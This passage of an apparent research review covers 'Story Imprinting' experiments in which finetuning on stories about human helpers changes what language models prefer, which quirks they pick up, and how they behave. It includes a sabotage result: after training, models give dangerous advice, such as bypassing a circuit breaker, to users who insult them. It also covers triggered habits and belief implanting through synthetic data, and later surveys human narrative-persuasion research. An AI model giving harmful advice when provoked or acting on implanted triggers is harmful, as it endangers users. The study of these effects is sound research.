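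The results for GPT-4.1 were less clear. It chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before finetuning, 67% after stories about helpers who liked them and 19% after stories about helpers who disliked them. But neutral stories also made it choose spreadsheets substantially less often, so the drop to 19% isn't evidence that it picked up the helpers' dislike. The Latin results were clearer. It chose Latin 43% of the time after stories about helpers who liked it, 30% after neutral stories and 15% after stories about helpers who disliked it.

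The model answers with one letter, so the test measures what the Assistant says it prefers, which is closer to self-description than to behavior. It doesn't show that the Assistant would avoid spreadsheet work or do it badly. The helpers in the stories did this work well whatever their body language suggested, so an Assistant that resembled them in every respect would also do it well.

### Is it only surface pattern matching?

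All finetuning teaches a model some patterns of wording. If the phrase "don't crow" appears in thousands of stories, the model may repeat it in a chat without having learned anything about the characters. *Story Imprinting* accepts that some of this will happen but gives four reasons why it can't explain the results.

The sabotage experiment gave the models no fixed phrase to copy. The insults and the bad advice vary from story to story, and an Assistant that recommends bypassing a circuit breaker can't have taken the sentence from a story about planning a holiday. Copying therefore can't explain the harmful replies. The evidence is less convincing about what triggers them, because the insults in the stories and in both tests all contained capital letters. A model could have learned to give bad advice after capitals and swearing without representing the user as hostile. The polite conversations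 can't rule this out, since they lacked both the capitals and the hostility. Better controls would be users who type delighted thanks in capitals or users who are cruel in lower case.

The spreadsheet experiment counters a different version of the objection, that the model repeats opinions characters have voiced. Its characters voice none, yet the Assistant states a preference. But the model may simply have linked spreadsheets to a mood without attributing that mood to the helper, since the stories about spreadsheets contained tense or gloomy words in one dataset and warm words in the other. The filter allowed passages that conveyed feeling through the setting alone, such as a description of air that seems to compress.

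There is some evidence about how such a link might influence a choice. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Story Imprinting*, these representations were extracted from stories about human characters, yet they predict the Assistant's preferences and can shift them. Spreadsheets might therefore activate something like unease in the model regardless of which character in the story had been uneasy. Moving the clenched hands and held breath from the helper to the person seeking help would test this. If the Assistant's preference shifted just as much, the model would have learned something other than the helper's attitude.

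The third reply relies on datasets in which two types of helper, such as a friendly one and a dismissive one, respond to the same trigger with different quirks. The Assistant mostly adopts the quirk of the type that resembles it. This rules out the simplest form of pattern matching, in which the trigger is linked directly to certain words, because such a link would ignore the difference between the helpers. But a match in style could still explain the result. Friendly helpers probably write more like the Assistant, with fuller explanations and a warmer tone, and the experimenters acknowledge that their characters may differ in tone and in other ways they didn't intend.

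Finally, a model might respond to the trigger only when it follows several helpful replies. In the stories with rival helpers, the trigger is an instruction not to do something, and it never comes in the first exchange. To test this, the experimenters put the instruction in the user's opening message, for example by asking how much to feed a puppy and adding that the Assistant mustn't recommend a grain-free diet. The Assistant still showed the quirks, and still favoured those of the friendlier helpers, though less often than in longer conversations. However, the instruction was worded much like those in the stories. The quirk was also limited to suddenly giving facts about bees or crows, so it is unknown whether sabotage would appear in a first reply.

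The experimenters don't conclude that the models do something other than pattern matching. They suggest that the patterns hold between internal states and not between words. Let L_T(x) be the model's internal state just after a trigger T in some text x, and let B be the behaviour that follows. Training on the stories teaches the model

L_T(story) → B

and the behaviour will appear in a chat to the extent that L_T(chat) is similar to L_T(story). An insulted pharmacist and an insulted chatbot would, on this view, put the model in similar enough states for the same response to follow. The account fits the results, but it doesn't specify how to measure the similarity. For now, the main evidence that two states are similar is that a behaviour passed from one to the other, so the account can't yet say in advance which stories will have an effect. Researchers could test it by comparing the states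 directly, before finetuning, and predicting which habits will carry over.

### Plotless stories with the Assistant as their author

None of the four replies explains why neutral stories change a model's answers, and the experimenters didn't investigate the cause. Neutral stories shifted GPT-4.1's answers away from spreadsheets, much as the control stories in the charity experiment shifted them toward future generations. This doesn't undermine the sabotage result, since benign stories raised the rate of harmful advice only from 0.3% to 0.9%. For preferences and opinions, only the differences between models trained on different stories are evidence about the characters' influence.

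The experimenters also describe the stories as very short, lacking a clear plot, and not meant to resemble typical fiction. A novel may show a habit a handful of times, in one character among dozens, with motives and consequences that complicate it. The spreadsheet stories show the same attitude thousands of times, each time in a helper doing roughly what the Assistant does. These datasets also contain plenty of the varied wording that GPT-3 needed before it acted on descriptions. The experiments show that a habit can pass from human characters to the Assistant under favourable conditions, but not how often ordinary fiction has this effect.

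A further difficulty is that the Assistant writes the stories during training. Anthropic compares a pretrained language model to an author who must model the psychology of the characters, and a human author can write a poisoner's dialogue without becoming more dangerous. But nothing in particular about finetuning keeps a model's own behavior separate from that of the characters it writes. Training on the sabotage stories made every piece of bad advice in them more probable in the Assistant's own turn. The Assistant may therefore have learned to write harmful advice after insults, largely regardless of which character gives it.

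The best evidence that a habit can spread without the Assistant having written the story comes from DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a base model. The experimenters finetuned it on the stories with rival helpers as plain text. Only afterwards did they introduce an assistant, by opening the prompt with sample dialogues in which a helpful and honest AI answers questions. This assistant also took up the friendly helpers' quirks. But those quirks were harmless, and the experimenters didn't run this test with the sabotage and spreadsheet stories. In those two experiments, the Assistant's role as author may still account for part of the effect.

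## Which characters a model takes after

With the rival helpers in its training stories, the Assistant mostly took up the quirks of the type that resembled it. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect. If the Assistant picked up habits just by writing about them, it should have taken equally from every character, since it wrote them all.

### Setting two characters against each other

Each dataset in the main experiments has 8,000 stories. In half of them, a friendly and knowledgeable helper answers a graduate student's technical questions. The other half feature a rival type, such as a person who resents being asked and wants the conversation to end. Partway through, the student firmly rules something out, which triggers one type of character to include facts about bees in every later reply and the other type to include facts about crows. In one story, a food scientist declares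 a contaminated dataset off limits, and her colleague responds by remarking on how crows hide food.

The quirks are deliberately silly because an assistant has no other reason to mention bees while discussing bathroom tiles. If it does, the habit almost certainly came from the characters who had it. Half of the stories about each type of character contain neither the trigger nor the quirk, which keeps the model from learning that such people talk about bees all the time.

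The test conversations came from the automated tool used in the sabotage experiment. They are about everyday matters, such as feeding a puppy or a weekend in Rome, and the user rules something out in the third message. A quirk counts only if its subject comes up in at least two replies, and a conversation can count for both quirks, one or neither.

One quirk may simply be easier to pick up than the other. The experimenters therefore built each dataset twice, with the quirks swapped, and averaged the results. These invented numbers show why that helps:

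| Dataset | Shows the friendly helper's quirk | Shows the dismissive helper's quirk | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly helper has bees, dismissive helper has crows | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Friendly helper has crows, dismissive helper has bees | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Average | 50% | 20% | 30 |

The top row makes the friendly helper look 50 points more influential, but there the friendly helper also had the easier quirk. When the dismissive helper has it, the gap shrinks to 10. If c is the advantage of being friendly and q is the advantage of bees over crows, then

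c + q = 50 and c − q = 10

so c is 30 and q is 20. The average of the two gaps is exactly c, because q raises one gap and lowers the other by the same amount. If the type of character made no difference, bees might score 40% and crows 20% in both datasets. The gaps would then be +20 and −20, with an average of zero.

However, swapping doesn't make the gaps from different experiments comparable. If a model hardly ever shows either quirk, the gap must be small, even if the type of character matters a lot.

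### Five rivals to the friendly helper

Kimi-K2.6 picked up the friendly helper's quirk more often than the rival's in all five pairings. The gap was widest with the dismissive helper, whose quirk appeared in about 10% of conversations, against about 50% for the friendly helper's. It was narrowest with a polite character who asks for help instead of giving it, whose quirk appeared in about 20%, against about 30% for the friendly helper's. The other rivals were a sarcastic helper whose advice is good, a colleague who works through the problem as an equal, and a saboteur who sounds like an expert but gives dangerous advice.

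The effect also appeared when the trigger was rudeness and the quirks were talking like a pirate and talking like Shakespeare. The experimenters tested GPT-4.1 with the dismissive, sarcastic and sabotaging rivals. It showed the quirks less often than Kimi-K2.6 but with the same preference.

In the help-seeker stories, the helper does the forbidding and the person seeking help starts talking about bees. In the tests, the user seeks help and does the forbidding. The friendly helper therefore had two advantages, since its role matched the model's and its trigger came from the person seeking help, as in the tests. The gap was still the smallest of the five, which suggests that a character's manner matters more than whether they are giving or receiving help. The friendly helper's rate was also lower in this pairing, at 30% instead of 50%. Perhaps the model had learned two responses to situations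 it could barely tell apart, and each made the other less frequent.

The gap for the dismissive helper may be large partly because a character who wants to leave a conversation says little. In the one complete story that *Story Imprinting* prints for each type, the friendly helper offers six facts about crows and the dismissive one offers two about bees. If those stories are typical, the model had more practice at the friendly helper's quirk.

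A character can resemble the Assistant without being good, as the saboteur does. In the printed story, he cheerfully advises a woman to keep her new dog shut in a kitchen cabinet. When the experimenters left out the friendly helper and paired the unhelpful types with each other, the saboteur and the sarcastic helper generally influenced the Assistant more than the dismissive helper did. They ran each pairing only once, so this ranking is tentative. If it holds, a character who gives dangerous advice in a professional tone has more influence than one who is merely rude and useless, and a model could easily pick up Odile Marsh's habit.

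### Changing the persona instead of the character

The Assistant takes after friendly helpers more than other characters. It might pick up habits most easily from friendly characters whatever its own personality, or from characters similar to itself. To find out which, the experimenters used system prompts to change the Assistant's personality after finetuning. The prompt for the sarcastic persona was a single sentence telling the model to speak in a sarcastic, eye-rolling style.

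Under that prompt, the model trained on stories about friendly and sarcastic helpers showed the sarcastic helper's quirk more often than the friendly helper's. A dismissive persona took after the dismissive helper. When the stories had only friendly and sarcastic helpers, it took after the sarcastic one, which suggests that a persona draws on the most similar character available. The saboteur and equal-colleague prompts had weaker effects and mostly made the friendly helper's quirk rarer.

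So the models had learned both quirks, but the default Assistant mainly showed one. A developer who tested only the default Assistant could miss a habit that appears when a customer's system prompt gives the model a different personality.

In a further experiment, the rival character is a helper who is sarcastic, puts a numbered list in every reply, and ends each reply with a sentence in French. After training, the experimenters used prompts that made the Assistant resemble him one feature at a time and forbade the features not yet added. As the Assistant gained features, the friendly helper's quirk generally became rarer and the rival's more common. With two features, the rival's quirk was already the more common one, and with all three, the friendly helper's had almost disappeared.

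This happened in both orders they tried. In one, the first two features were French and lists, and the prompt told the model to be polite and not at all sarcastic. The polite persona still took after the sarcastic character. A match in language and layout was enough, without any match in temperament. This supports the claim that more similarity brings more transfer, but it also makes the effect seem to depend less on similar personalities. In the stories, French sentences and numbered lists appear alongside the rival's quirk, so they may act as cues for it, much as the rubber-duck style brought out a second trait in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues.

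The effect doesn't depend on post-training either. When the experimenters used sample dialogues to get DeepSeek-V3.1 Base to play a helpful assistant, it favoured the friendly helper's quirk in all five pairings. They used other dialogues to get it to play Fred, an irritable friend who would rather watch television than answer questions. Fred favoured the quirks of the dismissive and sarcastic characters over the friendly helper's, but favoured the friendly helper's over those of the equal colleague and the help-seeker. Transfer in the base model was substantially weaker when the experimenters mixed the stories with pretraining-like text.

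### Characters with a Yale sweatshirt

Friendly and dismissive characters differ in many ways at once, so the experimenters looked for a trait that they could change by replacing a single name. They generated stories in which the helper's university appears on a mug, a sweatshirt or a diploma, with a placeholder for its name. They then filled in one of 19 elite universities, such as Yale or MIT, or one of 19 others, such as Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State. The two versions of each dataset differ only in these names.

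When a help-seeker said they were confused, one group of helpers made comparisons to otters and the other to octopuses. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirk of the elite-university helpers in 49.6% of conversations and that of the other helpers in 21.7%, although no one had trained it to think of itself as a graduate of any university.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The experimenters repeated the test with three pairs of animals, each with light and with full narration, and the elite helpers had more influence in all six cases. With light narration, the gap was 22 points for otters and octopuses, 25 for dolphins and elephants, and 14 for bees and crows. With full narration, it was 28, 3 and 6 points, respectively. The full versions mention the university about five times per story and the light ones about three, so more mentions did not reliably produce a bigger effect.

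With a low learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step), Kimi-K2.6 showed a large gap, 44.7% against 13.0%. At five times that rate, the gap nearly vanished (26.5% against 23.3%). The experiments with friendly and dismissive helpers used the higher rate and still produced clear differences, so a university's name seems to influence the model less than whether a helper is friendly or dismissive.

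Moral opinions followed the same pattern. In another set of stories, one character argues either that people should give high priority to protecting future generations or that people alive today come first. The charity results mentioned earlier came from models trained on these stories. The experimenters compared three versions of the same 6,000 stories. One version gave elite universities to the future-focused characters, another gave them to the present-focused characters, and the third assigned universities at random. They then tested the models with 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 choices between charities. The table shows how far the answers favoured the future.

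| Model and test | No stories | Universities at random | Elite characters favour the future | Elite characters favour the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 25.2% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1, charities | 16.3% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 44.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6, open questions | 23.3% | 61.3% | 84.2% | 61.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6, charities | 13.1% | 63.4% | 81.8% | 68.5% |

The last two columns differ by 13 to 34 points, and only the university names can account for that. But the effect isn't symmetrical. Kimi-K2.6 moved toward favouring the future when elite characters argued for it, but didn't move toward favouring the present when they argued for that, compared with random assignment. One possible reason is that longtermism, the view favouring future generations, developed largely at Oxford, which is on the elite list. Stories that pair elite universities with longtermism may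 therefore match what the model had already learned. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1's choice of charities moved a long way toward the present when elite characters took that side.

### Why elite universities might matter

*Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some evidence that models don't simply defer to prestigious sources. Researchers implanted false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents, then examined how deeply the models believed those facts. The models' beliefs matched the implanted facts equally well whether the documents were attributed to real people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to none that a reader would recognise. Replacing technical language with plain language did weaken belief somewhat. However, the documents in that study all supported the same claim, and a source's reputation could matter more when a model has read 3,000 stories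 on each side of a dispute.

*Story Imprinting* suggests two other explanations. The Assistant may resemble graduates of elite universities by accident, because both are experts on many technical subjects. Or post-training may have favoured this kind of persona because a model gives better answers when it represents the Assistant as such a person. The experimenters mention that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university, which fits both explanations.

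Anthropic says in *assistant axis*, a research summary, that even the people who shape the Assistant aren't always sure which kinds of character it draws on, so developers can't settle the question by checking what they intended. *Story Imprinting* describes that research as placing the default Assistant near helpful professionals in a space of human and nonhuman roles. This is at least compatible with an accidental resemblance to well-educated experts.

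The names on the two lists differ in fame as well as prestige, and famous names appear in far more of the text that models train on. The elite list also includes three European universities, while every institution on the other list is American. Adding universities that are famous but easy to get into, or selective but obscure, would help show whether prestige itself matters.

### Human characters and AI characters

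In preliminary experiments, *Story Imprinting* found that stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. The paper concludes that how a character behaves matters more than whether it is human or artificial.

They give no figures or details, so readers cannot tell whether the two effects were equal or the experiments were too small to detect a difference. The finding also concerns invented AIs in general. A story about an AI with the model's own name might have more influence, because the name would connect the story to the model's situation.

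### Does it matter who says "I"?

In all of these stories, a narrator describes the characters from outside. A model might take more from first-person text, which looks more like its own speech. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this by training models on the same sentences in four settings.

They started from a theory by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck that underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a few core beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, shape how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events. For each of three negative beliefs and their positive opposites, the team had GPT-4o write 343 short reactions that someone with that belief might have to everyday events such as a late bus. They then trained a separate version of each model on each set of reactions.

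To see whether the belief had spread beyond such reactions, they used a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The model writes nothing. Its choice is the reply r with the highest average log-probability per token in the context c:

score(r) = (1/|r|) Σ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here |r| is the number of tokens in the reply, and dividing by it keeps short replies from scoring higher just because they are short. The main measure uses 60 items of kinds that were not in the training, such as why something happened or what the person does about it. Before training, the models chose each belief on 16.7% of these items on average, so a shift of 22 points means the trained belief's share rose to about 39%.

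The team presented the sentences as the model's own replies in a conversation, as the thoughts of someone called Sam ("Sam thought:"), as entries in the model's own written record of its thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The shifts, in points, were:

| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Own thought record | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
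| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The model's own replies had the largest effect in all three models. The thought record is also written in the first person as the model, yet it had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage of own replies to the speaking role, meaning that the model produces the sentences as its own turns in a conversation, and not to grammatical person. How well the models learned the sentences doesn't explain the differences either, since Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet examples best and they had the least effect on it.

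The four settings also differ in format, as the team acknowledges. A thought record looks like a form and a worksheet looks like teaching material, which may weaken their effect regardless of whose sentences they contain. The experiment changed whose sentences they were and the setting they appeared in, but it kept the wording the same and never compared "I will fail" with "she thought she would fail". It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of narration in a story.

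For third-person stories, the most relevant result is that training on Sam's thoughts had 75% to 81% of the effect of training on the model's own replies. Training on another character's thoughts therefore still changes which replies a model prefers when asked about itself. This may be partly because the models weren't learning specifically about themselves. The team also gave them the questionnaire about Sam and about Jordan, who appeared in none of the training data. Models trained on Sam's thoughts shifted slightly more in their answers about Sam, and those trained on their own replies shifted slightly more in their answers about themselves, but within each setting the shifts for the model, Sam and Jordan were within 2.4 points of one another. The models seem to have learned how people in general react and applied this to themselves too.

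The training prompt in these experiments told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, so the "self" isn't quite the Assistant. With a standard assistant prompt, or none, the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size across ten models. Another check suggests that the shift arose partly because training made certain sentences more likely in general. Subtracting each reply's score after the bare instruction "Say something" reduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B to 6.1 points, and it no longer favoured the trained belief in particular.

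On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to believe themselves incapable also assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained to believe the opposite. But those models had trained on their own replies. It is an open question whether reading about Sam's self-doubt would also make a model withhold answers it knows.

### What counts as resemblance

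A character can resemble the Assistant in wording, role, temperament or social standing, and most of the comparisons change several of these together. The university experiment isolates standing best, and the French sentences and numbered lists show that format matters. Temperament is harder to isolate. The comparison with the saboteur comes closest, since he is meant to sound exactly like a good assistant. The Assistant was still more likely to show the friendly helper's quirk than his, so the effect of a character's advice may matter as well as how it sounds. But bad advice also changes the rest of the story. In the printed example, the woman with the new dog argues with the saboteur and finally walks out, which rarely happens to a good helper.

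Other kinds of resemblance remain untested. The characters' sex, age and nationality varied at random or not at all. The helpers in the main experiments all gave technical advice, so none were nurses, parents or priests. The experimenters also didn't vary how much a narrator approves of a character. Grammatical person needs its own test too, with the helper telling the story in one version and a narrator telling it in the other, while the events and dialogue stay the same. The two-step method for writing the stories would make that easy.

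## Identification and transportation in human readers

Most psychological research on how fictional characters influence people relies on two ideas, transportation and identification. Transportation is the absorption of a reader's attention, imagery and feelings in a story. Identification is taking on one character's perspective, feelings and goals while the story lasts. A reader can be absorbed in a crime novel without identifying with any of its characters.

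Researchers have usually measured what people think after a story and only sometimes what they do. This limits what we can learn from this research about behavior, since a person can watch a film about road safety, agree that speeding is dangerous, and still speed.

### Absorption in a story

In 1993, the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared readers to travellers who leave their own world, lose contact with parts of it, and come home somewhat changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) made this comparison measurable. In their account, a transported reader's attention, mental images and emotions all focus on the story's events. The reader may not notice someone walking into the room and, more importantly, may not think of facts that contradict what the story implies.

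They gave three reasons why this could change beliefs. An absorbed reader is less inclined to argue back. Vividly imagined events may shape attitudes somewhat as personal experience does. And a reader with strong feelings about a character may give more weight to what that character believes or suffers. The leading theories of persuasion at the time largely left out these processes and explained changes of mind by careful thought about arguments or by reliance on simple cues such as an expert's endorsement.

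Green and Brock's scale has 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 to 7, for a total score of 15 to 105. Eleven statements are general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". The other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular things in the story, usually its characters. One of the general statements is that the events of the narrative have changed the reader's life. This is a little awkward, because the scale is supposed to predict a story's effects and that statement describes one.

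Most of their experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl named Katie to death while she is out with her older sister. The scale is sensitive to plot, since the average score fell from 73.9 to 62.3 when the experimenters replaced the murder with a clown whose bubbles make Katie giggle.

In the first experiment, 97 students read about the murder and then rated beliefs that the story implies but never states. Green and Brock split the students at the median transportation score. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more frequent than the other half did. They were also more willing to restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients (95.9 against 87.5 out of 120), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Two further experiments gave similar results, though the differences for some beliefs were significant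 in one experiment and not in another. All the differences were significant when Green and Brock combined the three experiments.

These students were not assigned to be absorbed, so those who already thought the world was violent may have found the murder story more gripping. To check this, Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those beliefs did not predict how transported the students became, which counts against that explanation. A third trait, such as being easily upset, could still make people both more absorbed and more alarmed.

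Experimenters have to change transportation to show that it changes beliefs, and this proved surprisingly hard. In the second experiment, they told some students to immerse themselves in the story like an actor preparing for a role, and told others to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader (aged nine or ten). The instructions changed transportation scores only marginally, and several students in the second group said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten their task. In the third experiment, the experimenters gave the acting instructions to a larger group and found no effect.

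The fourth attempt succeeded. It used a less gripping story and required students to confirm that they had understood their instructions. In the story, a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an ice floe, each refuses to kill the other, and a pilot rescues them. The table compares the roughly 165 students who read it with students who read an unrelated story or none. The belief scores, from 1 to 7, measure agreement with the story's implied ideas about loyalty and friendship.

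| Group | Transportation | Beliefs in line with the story | Rating of the boy | Rating of the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story, or an unrelated one | – | 4.50 | – | – |
| Read while looking for hard words | 59.0 | 4.65 | 4.53 | 4.95 |
| Read normally | 63.8 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 5.42 |

Reading normally instead of hunting for words moved beliefs by 0.21 points, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). Some of that may be due to inattention, since the word-hunters also remembered the story slightly less well. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a true-or-false memory test (p = 0.10), but it was still significant when they adjusted instead for how many story elements students mentioned in their written thoughts (p = 0.04). The experimental support for transportation as a cause therefore comes from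 one short story and a small difference.

Absorption might work by making readers less critical. In the second experiment, students went back over "Murder at the Mall" and circled anything that seemed false. The more transported half drew 4.1 circles on average, compared with 10.5 for the less transported half. This fits the idea that absorbed readers are less critical, but noticing false details may also keep readers from becoming absorbed.

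### Taking on a character's point of view

The communication researcher Jonathan Cohen gave identification its standard definition in 2001. As OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2010) explains it, the reader or viewer imagines being the character, both feeling with the character (affective empathy) and adopting the character's goals and viewpoint (cognitive empathy). The encyclopedia entry *Identification* adds that people who identify with a character experience the plot from the character's position, not as outside observers.

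Identification is therefore different from resemblance, liking and imitation, though people often call them all by the same name. In the stories about Odile Marsh, the pharmacist gives bad advice to customers who insult her. A reader who works in a pharmacy resembles Marsh, and a reader who finds her funny likes her. A reader who feels the sting of the insult and wants the customer to suffer for it has identified with her. A reader who gives a rude stranger wrong directions the next day has imitated her. Any of these can happen without the others.

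Liking a character is the response most easily confused with identification, because readers identify more easily with characters they like. Liking also tends to accompany transportation. In all three experiments with "Murder at the Mall", the more transported students rated Katie more favourably. But when Green and Brock tested whether liking the characters could account for the link between transportation and beliefs, they found evidence that it did for only one of four beliefs, that crime doesn't pay.

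Tal-Or and Cohen (2010), in *Understanding audience involvement*, tried to manipulate identification and transportation separately. According to OnFiction, 80 people watched versions of the film *The Brothers McMullen* altered to tell them about either good or bad deeds by the hero, set in either his past or his future. Tal-Or and Cohen expected knowledge of the future to create suspense, and therefore transportation, because the viewer knows something the hero doesn't. They expected knowledge of his past to strengthen identification, because the viewer and hero know the same things.

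The first prediction was right and the second wrong. Learning about future deeds increased transportation but didn't change identification, and learning about past deeds didn't affect identification either. Good deeds increased identification but didn't affect transportation. Tal-Or and Cohen concluded that identification and transportation are distinct, and suggested that readers may warm to a character before they share the character's viewpoint.

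The experiment was small for a conclusion that depends partly on finding no effect. With 40 people on each side of a comparison, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect of good deeds on transportation. Good deeds also make a hero more likeable, so the higher identification scores may partly reflect liking.

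Some researchers don't separate identification from transportation. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) defines transportation as the extent to which someone empathises with the characters and imagines the plot, so that reality seems suspended. Its meta-analysis combines 132 effect sizes from 76 articles. Because the definition includes empathy with characters, a link between transportation and attitudes in that literature could be largely due to something close to identification.

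A cleaner way to change identification is to keep a story's events fixed and change which character's perspective it is told from. De Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues (2012) did this in two experiments in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion*. In the first, 120 people read a story about two characters with opposing goals, told from the perspective of one or the other. Readers identified more with the character whose perspective they read, and their attitudes moved toward that character's side. The second experiment, with 200 people and a different story, used characters with opposing opinions. Identification with both characters helped explain how perspective affected readers' attitudes.

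This is better evidence than a correlation between absorption and belief, because the experimenters randomly assigned each person a version. It shows that perspective changes attitudes. The claim that it does so *through* identification is less secure, because it depends on a mediation analysis, which checks whether a treatment's effect shrinks after controlling for an intermediate measure. The experimenters assigned the perspective but only measured identification. A character who narrates can also explain their reasons, and those reasons could persuade a reader who doesn't identify with the character at all.

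In *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking*, Kaufman and Libby (2012) describe experience-taking, a more extreme form of identification in which readers temporarily lose track of themselves and simulate a character's thoughts, feelings and goals as if these were their own. In ordinary perspective-taking, readers imagine how things look to someone else but remain aware of themselves as separate. On this account, anything that reminds readers of who they are should reduce experience-taking, and in one of the experiments, people who read in front of a mirror did less of it.

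### Resemblance between reader and character

The evidence on whether people identify more with characters who are like them is mixed, although a language model's persona does take more from characters that resemble it. Cohen and Tal-Or's *Antecedents of identification* treats similarity as one possible cause of identification, along with features of the narrative, the character, the audience and the setting in which people watch or read.

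*Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification* (Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders, 2016) reports two studies that compared the effects of perspective and similarity on identification. In the first, 120 people, half of them law students, read about a conflict between a lawyer and an opponent, narrated by one or the other. The second had the same design, but with a general practitioner and medical students in place of the lawyer and law students. Both the perspective and the reader's field of study influenced identification.

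The influence of perspective is better established than the influence of similarity between reader and character, because experimenters can randomly assign the perspective but not whether a reader has studied law. Law students may take a fictional lawyer's side because they recognise themselves in the character, or because they know more about the legal question and think the lawyer is right. They may also have chosen law because of attitudes they share with lawyers.

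In *Does Character Similarity Increase Identification and Persuasion?*, Cohen, Weimann-Saks and Mazor-Tregerman (2018) tested the popular assumption that it does and found little support for it. Resemblance may matter only when it concerns what the story is about, which would reconcile this finding with the one about lawyers and doctors. A reader who shares a character's profession has a stake in a professional dispute, but one who shares only the character's age or home town may have no reason to care how it ends. Testing this guess would require stories in which the same shared trait is central in one version and incidental in another.

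### How far beliefs and attitudes move

Single experiments of this kind often have one or two hundred participants and one story, so their results depend heavily on chance and on the choice of story. Meta-analyses average over many. Two of them compared people who had received a story with people who had received no message or an irrelevant one, but they report their results on different scales. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, use the correlation r between receiving a story and agreeing with it. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, report differences in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to a difference d in standard deviations by

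d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so that r = 0.17 corresponds to 2 × 0.17 / 0.985, or about 0.35. The table puts both on the same footing.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard, r | Converted to standard deviations | Rahmani and colleagues, standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) |
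| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) |

A difference of 0.28 means the average person who received a story holds attitudes closer to its message than about 61% of those who didn't. If the story had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The change is modest for any individual, but it could matter a good deal across a television audience of millions.

The newer meta-analysis covers 63 such comparisons from 47 papers. It found no sign that small studies reported larger effects, a pattern that would have suggested that researchers had published only their successes. Its search for studies stopped at the end of 2020, and it included only film, television, radio and podcasts, so its averages don't directly measure effects on readers.

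Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, did include print. Across 25 studies with 9,330 people, the average effect was small, at r = 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Stories in audio and video had a significant effect, but printed ones didn't. As Oschatz and Marker (2020) point out in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, that meta-analysis compared stories with non-narrative health messages, so the average measures how much more stories persuade people than those messages do. A printed story could therefore persuade people quite well without outperforming a non-narrative message that also persuades them.

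Researchers still dispute whether stories have any such advantage. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 experimental comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so the data are compatible with no advantage. Oschatz and Marker also analyzed 14 studies, but chose ones that tested a single exposure and measured its effects both immediately and later. They found stories more persuasive for attitudes and intentions, but not for beliefs. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 systematic reviews and found an overall advantage for narratives, with mixed evidence when narratives were compared with statistics.

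These disagreements probably reflect how few direct comparisons there are. It is reasonably clear that a story changes opinions compared with no message, but much less clear that the message needs to be a story. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of entertainment may be that people choose to watch it, which experiments miss when they make every participant watch.

Theory doesn't settle how long the effects should last. Absorbed readers may not think hard about the issues, and a change of mind that involved little thought could fade quickly. But readers may also keep thinking about an absorbing story for days, so that the effect holds or even grows. Or, as new messages arrive, the effects of all earlier ones may fade at the same rate.

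Rahmani and colleagues report an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations when researchers measured outcomes immediately, and 0.20 when they waited between a week and two years. The two figures come from different studies, so comparing them does not reliably show how well the effect lasts. Almost all of the studies that followed the same people over time found that it declined. Oschatz and Marker found that stories kept their advantage over non-narrative messages at the later measurement, but the effects of both may have faded. Melanie Green, who developed the transportation scale, and Appel (2024) are similarly cautious in a review, writing that a narrative world changes people "at least temporarily".

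### What people do afterwards

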